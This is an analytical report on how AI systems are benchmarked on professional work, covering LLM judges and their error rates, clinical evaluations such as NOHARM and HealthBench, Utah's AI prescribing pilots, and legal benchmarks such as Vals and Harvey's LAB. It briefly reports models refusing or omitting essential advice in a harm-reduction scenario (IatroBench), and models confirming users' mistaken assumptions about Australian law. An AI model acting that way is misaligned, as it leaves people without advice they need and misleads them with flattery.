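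A model used as a judge doesn't necessarily favour its own answers. In *Xpertbench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge and came last out of 14 models. On DAYJOB, the judge and the leading model are both versions of Claude. The lead could still be real, but grading a sample with another company's model would be an easy way to check. FinProBench goes further and uses a panel of judges from four model families.

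Judges' mistakes also matter more under all-or-nothing scoring. ProfBench's judge makes many errors on individual criteria, but most of them cancelled out, so its overall scores for the three models were within about 1.3 points of the experts'. Errors can't cancel out when one failed criterion fails the whole deliverable. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, flawless work on a 62-criterion rubric passes only 54% of the time.

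### The Remote Labor Index's judge

The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens the AI's and the freelancer's deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its pass threshold using four earlier models, whose combined success rate according to human graders was 3.3%. They then tried it on two models it hadn't seen:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
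|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overstated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3. It still ranked the models much as human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. The Center therefore considers it useful for tracking relative progress, but not for measuring how much work AI can do.

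It explains that the failure occurs because grading these projects requires the same computer skills that AI agents lack. A judge has to open GPT-5.5's 3D model and inspect the geometry to notice that the attractive bathroom picture didn't come from it. Newer AI models produce more convincing work, so a judge that relies on appearances makes more mistakes when grading them.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

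Evaluators can estimate the true success rate if they know how often the judge is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable work that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable work that it fails. The observed pass rate includes both correct and incorrect passes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

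true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

As an illustration, suppose that sensitivity is 0.90, specificity is 0.87 and 6% of deliverables are truly acceptable. Out of 1,000 deliverables, the judge passes 54 of the 60 acceptable ones and 122 of the 940 unacceptable ones. The observed rate is 17.6%, almost three times the true rate, and over two-thirds of the passes are wrong. The formula recovers the right answer:

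(0.176 + 0.87 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.87 − 1) ≈ 0.06

These values are hypothetical, but they show how a judge that is right almost 90% of the time can produce an error as large as the one for GPT-5.5.

The correction is very sensitive to the specificity estimate. For the same observed rate, the formula gives a true rate of 3.5% if specificity is 0.85 and 9.5% if it is 0.90. To estimate a specificity of about 0.87 to within three percentage points, experts would have to grade around 480 unacceptable deliverables, twice the number of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

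Error rates from older models may not apply to newer ones either. The index's judge passed only about 3% of the earlier models' work, so its specificity on that work must have been at least 97%. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human graders passed 6.25%, so its specificity there must have been 88% or less. Correcting GPT-5.5's result with the earlier specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 90% would have given about 17%, still far above the human graders' figure.

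Using the judge to choose which work people grade may be more practical. For GPT-5.5, human graders could check all roughly 43 projects that the judge passed and a random 100 of the 197 it failed. If none of those 100 were acceptable, the judge would probably have missed at most four acceptable projects, and people would have graded 143 projects instead of 240.

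## Evaluations of clinical work

In medicine, a bad answer that a grader passes could injure a patient. Clinical evaluations therefore need to count severe mistakes separately from average quality, and to count failures to act as well as harmful actions. Licensing exams do neither, and models already score near the maximum on them. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui et al., 2025) reports a best accuracy of about 99% on MedQA.

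### What licensing exams leave out

Exam questions list the right answer among the options and include the facts needed to choose it, whereas clinicians have to gather the facts themselves. A patient with a sore arm may not mention chest pain unless someone asks, and an important test result may be buried in an old record. Clinicians also write notes that colleagues rely on, so leaving an allergy out of a note can harm the patient months later.

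Clinicians also have to decide what not to do. For a simple urinary infection, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) lists a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back as appropriate, and unnecessary scans, opioids and a trip to the emergency department as inappropriate. A multiple-choice exam rarely detects overtreatment, because the candidate can pick only one option.

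The right decision is often uncertain even when the facts are clear. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks and she wants to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving her the dose, with a detailed plan that sounded careful and included a slower infusion, protective drugs and close monitoring. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the dose, speaking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one.

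Medical journal cases are harder than exam questions, but their writers have already gathered and arranged the facts. Stanford HAI reports that a Microsoft system of several AI agents scored 85.5% on such cases, against 20% for physicians. The physicians worked without their usual tools, so the result is weak evidence about how the system compares with a doctor at work. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, nevertheless classifies a set of 1,113 journal cases as a test of practice.

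### Conversations about health

OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to practice because the model has to write a free-text reply to a patient or clinician. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to build the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation, so a reply can lose credit for not asking about something important.

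Bedi and colleagues call the conversations single-turn. Many contain several messages, but the model writes only the final reply, so it never has to respond to a patient's answer to its own question. They also object that the rubrics reward exhaustive, risk-averse replies. Such replies suit an advice line that patients use alone, but a doctor who wants a quick second opinion may prefer three sentences to a full page.

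OpenAI followed it with HealthBench Professional, which uses real conversations that clinicians had with AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 beat human doctors who had unlimited time and web access. The physicians in the Microsoft comparison had much worse conditions. But OpenAI's comparison still used written answers, where a model's thoroughness is a bigger advantage than it would be in a ten-minute appointment.

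### A wider range of hospital tasks

Answering questions is only part of clinical work. For MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues listed 98 tasks and asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to check the list. The clinicians rated its coverage 4.21 out of 5 and suggested additions that brought it to 121 tasks. The final tasks fall into five categories and 22 subcategories. The 35 benchmarks cover them unevenly, and 15 of the subcategories have only one benchmark each.

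The first nine models, all from 2024 or early 2025, had these ranges of average scores:

| Category | Example of a task | Scores (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Drafting a reply to a patient's message | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | Writing up a visit | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | Turning clinical data into evidence | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | Checking for drug interactions | 0.61–0.76 |
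| Administration and workflow | Sorting referrals | 0.53–0.63 |

Models' higher scores on notes than on paperwork don't show that they are better at notes, because part of the gap may come from the grading. Three AI judges rate free-text answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, while many structured tasks require an exact match.

The judges are also less reliable than the headline result suggests. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians. But this result comes from only 56 answers, and the 95% interval for the judges is 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes alone, the judges did worse than clinicians (0.31 against 0.46). All three judges were also among the nine models tested. The Healthcare AI Challenge avoids this conflict by having clinicians rate the models.

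Some reference answers were also faulty. In a test of summarising radiology reports, the reference summary sometimes included facts from the patient's record that the model had never received. Bedi and colleagues found that removing these cases didn't change the ranking.

DeepSeek R1 led the first ranking, winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with other models. By 5 February 2026, GPT-5 was first with 70.3%, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a model's win rate depends on which other models are included.

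### Real referral cases

NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests what a model recommends when a doctor asks for specialist advice. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a specialist reads the patient's chart and answers a primary care doctor's written question.

Three physicians sampled a database of 4,356 consultations and picked 149 candidate cases. Specialists approved 100 of them, ten in each of ten specialties. They also chose ten changes to each case that shouldn't affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The original and altered cases made 1,100 tasks in total. Every model did worse on the altered versions, so some of their good advice depended on how the case was written.

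To build the rubrics, the researchers had eight models propose good and bad actions for each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. The rubrics could omit an important action that none of the eight models proposed, which might hide a blind spot that models share. But for the listed actions, the ratings are a good measure of expert opinion, because the three physicians' scores fell within two points of one another for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions.

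### How NOHARM counts omissions

A model commits an error of commission if it recommends something harmful, and an error of omission if it leaves out something the patient needs. NOHARM uses the same scale for both:

| Rating | Meaning | Error and severity |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | The doctor should do this | Omitting it is a mild, moderate or severe error |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it is a mild, moderate or severe error |

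An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it drops to the next level down.

The main score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that experts consider appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the model includes. Both weight mild, moderate and severe items 1, 8 and 24. The combined score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

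Suppose a patient needs to go to the emergency department (weight 24), start a drug (8), repeat a blood test (1) and book a follow-up visit (1). The weights add up to 34, and three invented plans would score as follows:

| Plan | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the emergency visit | 100% | 10/34 = 29% | 45% |
| Only the emergency visit | 100% | 24/34 = 71% | 83% |
| All four, plus a dangerous drug (24) | 34/58 = 59% | 100% | 74% |

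The first plan includes three of the four actions but gets the lowest score, because it misses the one that matters most. The third plan scores fairly well despite the dangerous drug. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the share of cases with at least one severe error, which would count against the first and third plans equally.

Across 20 recent models and four clinical AI tools, this share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a test that checked only for dangerous advice would have missed most of the potential harm.

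The researchers also scored a doctor who does nothing, and found that this would risk severe harm in 37% of cases. Compared with inaction, the worst model reduced the rate of severe harm by about a third, and the best system by 92%. Inaction is a useful baseline where patients wait months for a specialist, but the specialist is a better one where patients can see one the next day.

The omission count is probably somewhat too high. The automated judge often marks an action as missing if the model only implied it, and many omissions concern counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. However, the judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). Wu and colleagues caution that the rates apply to this set of cases and are not estimates of how often patients would be harmed.

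Refusing to answer can also be an omission. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from missing advice on a scale from 0 (best) to 4 (worst). In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous), GPT-5.2 scored 4, while Gemini and Claude Opus scored 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several urgent scenarios, so a model can be reliable in an emergency and still leave out essential advice on a sensitive subject.

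### Specialised tools against general models

In NOHARM, the four clinical tools, which search medical references before answering, made fewer severe errors than general models. A paper in *Nature Medicine* reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026. Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on three benchmarks.

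Both results could be right because the tests differ. One of the three benchmarks was a set of 500 MedQA questions, where knowledge counts for more than a complete plan. Results also depend on the prompt. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete recommendations, general models improved but clinical tools got worse, perhaps because the clinical tools' built-in instructions already include this request.

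Wu and colleagues also tested some products both through a direct software connection and by typing cases in by hand. The results were worse every time when cases were typed in, though the test dates differed somewhat. A hospital should therefore test a tool the way its doctors will use it.

### How averages hide rare harm

Suppose model A scores 90 out of 100 on every case. Model B scores 95 on 98% of cases, but gives dangerous advice and scores 0 on the other 2%. B has the higher average (0.98 × 95 = 93.1), yet it would endanger 20 of every 1,000 patients. The average doesn't show whether B's better advice to the other 980 is worth that danger, because the answer depends on how severe the harm is.

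One remedy is to ask a model the same question several times and score its worst answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that top models' average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were still about a third below those averages. Repetition also helps expose rare failures. A model that answers a question dangerously 2% of the time has a 28% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer in 16 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁶).

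Repeating a question can't replace testing more kinds of patient. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are 11 versions each of 100 cases, and results on versions of the same case are closely related. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of versions per case and r is how similar their results are. Wu and colleagues report an r between 0.5 and 0.85, so the 1,100 tasks contain about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones.

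The lowest severe-error rate, 2.9%, has a margin of error of roughly 2.4 to 3 points either way, so the true rate on similar cases could be below 1% or close to 6%. The gap between 2.9% and 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance, but small differences among the best systems could be.

Other studies find severe or unsafe advice at broadly similar rates. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe, depending on the model. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, and the two studies define harm differently.

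### How privacy limits the use of real records

Bedi and colleagues cite a review in which just 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient records, while about 64% covered only licensing exams and diagnosis. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 report, nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated scenarios. Both findings can be true because a study can use neither simulations nor patient records, relying instead on exam questions or published cases, for example.

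Real patient records are valuable for evaluation because they contain contradictions, private abbreviations and details that turn out not to matter. But hospitals can't freely send them to AI companies or publish them, and even a record without a name may identify someone with a rare disease.

One option is to keep the test inside the hospital. Fourteen of MedHELM's 35 benchmarks are private, and another seven require permission to access. Of the 13 benchmarks that Bedi and colleagues created, 12 use health records. Keeping a benchmark private keeps its answers out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions or correcting errors in the answer key.

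Wu and colleagues instead rewrote each case by hand, changing details such as ages, laboratory values and medication lists while trying to preserve the medical problem. They published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. Like other cleaned-up files, the rewritten cases may be easier than the originals. In 61% of cases, specialists also adjusted the recommendations or added missing details, whereas a model in a clinic would have to identify missing details itself.

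### When doctors and patients use the model

A model's advice helps only if someone acts on it. In a randomised study that also used NOHARM cases, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans were modestly better in both conditions that allowed AI, but physicians with AI still scored below the best models working alone.

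Many physicians barely used the assistant. Those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Their own plans combined with all of its advice would have scored higher than either alone, so each included good recommendations that the other missed.

A physician may have had a good reason to leave something out. The rubric rewards complete plans, and busy physicians aren't used to writing down every routine follow-up. Physicians who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't, but Wu and colleagues warn against attributing this gap to AI, because the physicians chose whether to use it.

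Members of the public benefited even less from the models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to read descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home, name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling a doctor or an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

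People using a chatbot named a relevant condition in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Neither result was better than the control group's.

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the risk to the fact that chatbots tend to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. The three models tested are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and people who are actually ill might describe them better, or panic and describe them worse. But the study is strong evidence that a near-perfect exam score can greatly overstate how much a model helps the public.

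*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a study of an AI assistant in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. Wu and colleagues cite it among studies in which experts reviewed cases afterwards for errors. Experts can judge the cases they review, but Wu and colleagues argue that such reviews can't systematically detect rare, severe failures.

### Utah's acne pilot

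An AI system in Utah now prescribes acne treatments to real patients while doctors check its decisions. The one-year pilot began in October 2026. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with an app from Nolla Health, and the app can then prescribe a treatment. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne.

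Oversight loosens in three stages:

1. **The first 100 patients.** Physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. **Up to 500 patients.** The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. **Later patients.** A physician reviews a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

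To move to the next stage, the system must meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The state must also approve the move in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

The agreement target is a reasonable filter. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, the system would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement in the first 100 cases. But a simple agreement rate gives the same weight to a slightly unsuitable cream and a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. Physicians who see the AI's choice first may also accept it too readily, a problem known as automation bias. Agreement would be more convincing if they chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

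The safety target is much less informative with so few patients. If no serious events occur in n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because serious harm should be far rarer than this, but the same numbers of patients would be too few for riskier drugs.

A 10% sample can also miss rare mistakes. If 5 of 1,000 prescriptions are unsafe, the sample has a 59% chance of missing all five (0.9⁵). Reviewing every reported side effect can catch some of these mistakes, but it can't catch a skin cancer that the system mistook for acne, at least until someone notices the cancer.

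The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows approved outside auditors to receive patient-level data without identifying details. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm and states that the permission is not an endorsement. The agreement can't waive federal law, and law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system may count as a medical device that needs federal review.

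Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a similar structure. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend the pilot in April 2026, three months after it began. Nolla consulted the board before launching its own pilot.

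## Evaluations of legal work

A correct statement of Utah law may be wrong in Queensland. The Australian law firm Allens (2025) had 23 senior lawyers mark chatbots' answers to questions in ten areas of Australian law. Most of the models occasionally gave answers that were mostly or completely wrong, sometimes because they applied another country's law. Allens also found that the models tended to confirm a user's assumption instead of correcting it.

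A legal answer also needs authorities, meaning the statutes and court decisions that support it. Each one has to exist, still be good law and support the claim it is cited for. By October 2025, there were over 370 reported cases worldwide of people filing court papers with AI-invented citations or faulty AI analysis.

Drafting is harder to mark because several versions may be acceptable. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that lawyers have no agreed measure of a good contract. Client files are also confidential, so a law firm usually can't give testers its best examples.

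### Seven tasks in the first Vals study

In February 2025, Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* compared four legal AI products with lawyers. Eight law firms, including Reed Smith and Fisher Phillips, contributed over 500 samples with model answers. Vals AI moved the legal research samples to a later study. The seven published tasks have 240 questions. The scores are percentages, and a dash means the seller didn't enter its product or withdrew it.

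| Task | Questions | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey Assistant | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from documents | 30 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | **75.1** | 64.0 |
| Answering questions about a document | 30 | 70.1 | 89.6 | 72.7 | **94.8** | 74.0 |
| Summarising documents | 20 | 50.3 | **77.2** | 58.9 | 72.1 | 62.4 |
| Redlining (proposing or reviewing contract changes) | 20 | **79.7** | – | 53.6 | 59.4 | – |
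| Analysing court transcripts | 30 | 53.7 | – | 64.8 | **77.8** | – |
| Building chronologies | 10 | **80.2** | 78.0 | – | **80.2** | 66.9 |
| Researching company filings | 100 | **70.1** | – | – | – | 55.2 |

Vals AI's table gives Harvey a score of 65.0% for redlining, but its text gives 59.4%. The task has 69 criteria, and 59.4% matches 41 of 69, while no whole number of criteria gives 65.0%.

A legal services company, Cognia Law, found "average" independent lawyers with suitable skills for the comparison. The lawyers received the questions as ordinary client work and didn't know they were in a study. They had two weeks and the same instructions and documents as the AI products, and they worked without generative AI. Some documents ran to 900 pages. On the tasks that every seller entered, the lawyers averaged 39 minutes per answer. Harvey Assistant took 29 seconds, and Oliver, the slowest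 product, took about six minutes.

An automated judge checked each answer against the law firm's model answer, one criterion at a time. For most tasks, the score was the share of all criteria met, which tends to favour long answers. For example, one question was whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach. The lawyers correctly answered yes but, unlike every AI product, didn't mention that the other side sometimes had time to fix the problem first.

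A client would probably want to know about that grace period, so the lawyers lost marks for a real omission. But nobody had told them who would read the answer or how much detail to give, and they tended to write the minimum. Their score of 50.3% on summaries may reflect how little they wrote more than how well they understood the documents.

The judge's mistakes could also affect the comparison. Vals AI gave failing scores a second review, which corrects unfair failures but leaves undeserved passes in place.

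Vals AI publishes margins of one standard error, so the usual 95% margins are about twice as wide. Even with the wider margins, the best product's lead over the lawyers in document questions and summaries is too large to be chance, and its lead in transcripts probably is too. Harvey's four-point lead in text extraction could easily be chance. The lawyers' lead in redlining is probably real.

One redlining question shows why the products struggled. The task was to identify the only marked change in a contract, a new paragraph, and explain its effect. The lawyers found the change easily. Vincent AI failed to distinguish the new text from the old, while Harvey Assistant listed the real change along with many that nobody had made. Grading only on whether an answer includes the right change would give Harvey's answer credit, even though a lawyer would have to check every item on its list.

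Conditions were less equal in filings research. The lawyers could use Google and the official search page, while some AI products may not have had access to every type of filing. Oliver was also the only product left in that task.

Confidentiality also limited the study. Firms couldn't share their past work for clients, so they had to write new reference answers. Vals AI also dropped a planned task on searching large collections of records for evidence, because it had no suitable data.

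### Two hundred research questions

In October 2025, Vals AI published a separate *VLAIR* study of legal research. It tested ChatGPT and three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about US law. Lawyers with research experience, supplied by a US law firm, served as the comparison. They had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. They received the questions in the same wording as the products and could not get answers to follow-up questions.

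This time lawyers and law librarians marked the answers, without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people marked each answer, and a third checked any score of zero.

| Criterion | Weight | Full marks | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0–3) | 50% | Correct, with only minor omissions | No answer, or wrong in substance |
| Authoritativeness (0–3) | 40% | Cites the model answer's sources, with only minor errors of form | No citations, or none that support the answer |
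| Appropriateness (0–2) | 10% | Clear enough to send to a client at once | Needs a significant rewrite |

With these weights, a dangerous answer can score well. Suppose an answer is correct and clear but cites one expected case and one that doesn't exist. It could get one of three points for authoritativeness and up to 73% overall (50 + 13.3 + 10). A lawyer who filed it could face disciplinary action. An answer that is wrong in substance but cites the right sources could score up to 50%.

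The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialised products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialised products did better on authoritativeness, averaging six points more than ChatGPT. According to Legal Cheek, the appropriateness scores were 70% for the specialised products, 67% for ChatGPT and 60% for the lawyers. A firm that pays for a specialised product may therefore benefit more from better sources than from better answers.

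Some of the detailed figures don't fit these totals. Vals AI reports that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, they led by an average of 9 points. That would put AI at least 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the reported gap is 5 to 9 points. This may be because the detailed comparison used the best product on each question. The overall scores are safer to quote.

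The lawyers did best when a question depended on context. One question was about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers understood that this meant a financial sponsor selling securities, and scored 100%. The AI products scored from 3% to 80%, and some treated it as a question about real estate.

Answers covering more than one jurisdiction scored 14 points lower on average, though there were only 14 such questions. One of them shows how a legal answer key can go out of date between the writing of a question and the test. The task was to count the states that require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, written as of March 2025, listed three states and noted that Colorado's law would lapse on 1 July. Vals AI collected the responses during the first three weeks of July, when only two of the laws were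 in force, and ChatGPT named those two.

The questions also included hints such as "Search California primary law", so the products didn't have to work out which law applied. A lawyer with a new client often has to do that first.

Vals AI planned to repeat its studies every year, but it does not appear to have released a 2026 edition so far. In 2026 it did publish results on a benchmark from Harvey, one of the sellers in its first study.

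### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

The Vals studies mostly test single questions, while Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) tests whole assignments like the change-of-control memo. Grupen and colleagues launched it in May 2026 with 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and over 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. They divided real client matters into the tasks a partner would give an associate. The instructions average fifty words, so the agent has to find most of the information it needs in the files.

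Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, report that every model completed less than 10% of the private test tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most, 7.1%, at about $51 and 22 minutes per task. GPT-5.5 completed 2.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 0.8%.

They also report that a different model led in each of three groups of practice areas and conclude that law firms should use several models. The evidence for this is weak. If the private set had 120 tasks, as it did in later runs, GPT-5.5 completed only two or three of them. Its lead in regulatory work could therefore depend on a single task.

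In records of how agents worked, those that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 points higher on average, and those that skipped any review scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best score is 7.1%. They don't prove that revision improves scores, because better models may revise more often.

Others have since run the benchmark with newer models. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* covers the public tasks, which now number 1,749 and include contracting tasks for in-house lawyers. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* cover the 120 private tasks.

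| Results from (2026) | Run by | Tasks | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Grupen and colleagues | Private | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% |
| July | Artificial Analysis, first version | Private | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% |
| August | Mercor | Public | Claude Opus 5 | 17.8% |
| October | Mercor | Public | – | 27.4% |
| November | Vals AI | Private | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% |
| December | Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Private | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% |

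Models have clearly improved, but the scores in the table don't form a single trend because the runs used different tasks, software and judges. Before the November run, Harvey also removed 17 criteria from the benchmark that no deliverable could satisfy. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, so those 17 could have made up to 14% of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. Vals AI also fixed a fault that had prevented judges from seeing tracked changes in Word documents, which could have made a correct redline look wrong.

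Pass rates are much lower on Harvey's benchmark than on the legal part of APEX-Agents, whose rubrics have far fewer criteria. GPT-6 Astra passes 73.4% of the APEX-Agents tasks in Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, but it completed 8.6% of tasks in the December run of Harvey's benchmark. Its average partial-credit scores are almost the same, at 88.9% and 90.6% respectively, so most of the gap seems to come from the number of criteria the model has to meet at once.

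### Checking facts and citations

A rubric that checks whether a memo contains the right points can miss invented ones. In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis therefore checks every deliverable against the source documents. If it finds a material hallucination, meaning an invented or false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, the task scores zero. Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations strongly affect which outputs lawyers prefer.

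This check changes the ranking considerably. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than the leader's 94.4%, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 hallucinations. A firm that compared models only by the share of criteria met might have chosen the one whose memos most needed checking.

Checking a memo's legal citations is harder than comparing the memo with the files in a folder. Alexander (2026), in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel, checks citations in its own benchmark, CoCoBench. Over 100 legal experts have contributed to hundreds of tasks, each with a realistic request, documents and a reference answer. The evaluation covers both the finished work and the record of what the agent cited and where it found it.

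CoCoBench separates several kinds of failure: claims without a citation, faulty reasoning, invented authorities, and real authorities that don't support the claim. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) argues that the last kind can be the most dangerous. A reader can catch an invented case by looking it up, but if the case is real and the claim sounds plausible, the reader has to check the cited passage to find the mistake.

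The post also reports results for CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks, each estimated to take a lawyer six hours. The product finished each in under eight minutes. Attorneys judged its answer stronger than the expert-written one on nearly 40% of tasks. The post doesn't separate ties from losses on the rest, so the product might have matched the experts on most of them or lost nearly all of them.

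### Sellers' tests and outside tests

Harvey, which produced LAB, and Thomson Reuters, which produced CoCoBench, both sell legal AI. Anyone can inspect LAB's public tasks and rubrics, and outside organisations have run its private set. This makes LAB's results easier to trust than a score that only the seller can reproduce.

The scores companies report for their own products can differ greatly from those in outside evaluations. Thomson Reuters' *Legal AI Benchmarking* (2024) reports that CoCounsel had pass rates of 98.8% for extracting contract data and 90.6% for summaries. Four months later, CoCounsel scored 73.2% for extraction and 77.2% for summaries in the Vals study. The questions were different, so the gap doesn't show that Thomson Reuters inflated its results. One of the company's sample questions was whether an agreement contained a particular closing condition, whereas the hardest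 extraction question in the Vals study required 40 details from three credit agreements.

Guha and colleagues describe a similar gap for a Thomson Reuters research tool. It hallucinated on 33% of queries in an academic test, and the company responded that its internal testing had found an error rate of 10%. Outsiders can't explain the difference without knowing how the company built its test. In another example, the legal AI company Paxton AI advertised over 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was only to recognise whether one court case explicitly overruled another, which simple word-counting programs can do almost perfectly.

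DAYJOB: Law, from the data company Surge AI, covers contract review, due diligence, research memos, regulatory filings and litigation support. Agents have to work out what the client needs. In Harvey's benchmark, a partner's request is short but usually names the document to write, so Surge AI's test may put more weight on deciding what to do.

Legalbenchmarks.ai is led by practitioners rather than a vendor. Two of its members, Anna Guo and Mohamed Al Mamari, also helped mark the Vals research study. Practising lawyers know which mistakes would embarrass them in front of a client, but marking takes time they could otherwise bill for. Vals AI estimated that marking its first study by hand would have taken one person over 400 hours.

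### Lawyers working with AI

Most firms expect a lawyer to check and edit what AI produces, and the quality of that joint work can't be calculated from the lawyer's and the AI's separate scores. In the first Vals study, the lawyers met 70.1% of the criteria for document questions and Vincent AI met 72.7%. If they missed criteria independently and a lawyer kept every correct point from both answers, the joint answer would meet about 92% (1 − 0.299 × 0.273). A lawyer who sent Vincent AI's answer unread would score 72.7%, and one who cut correct points to keep the answer short could score lower.

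In the randomised trial *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students completed six legal tasks using Vincent AI, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and saved time. Work done with o1-preview contained more hallucinations than work done without AI, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as many.

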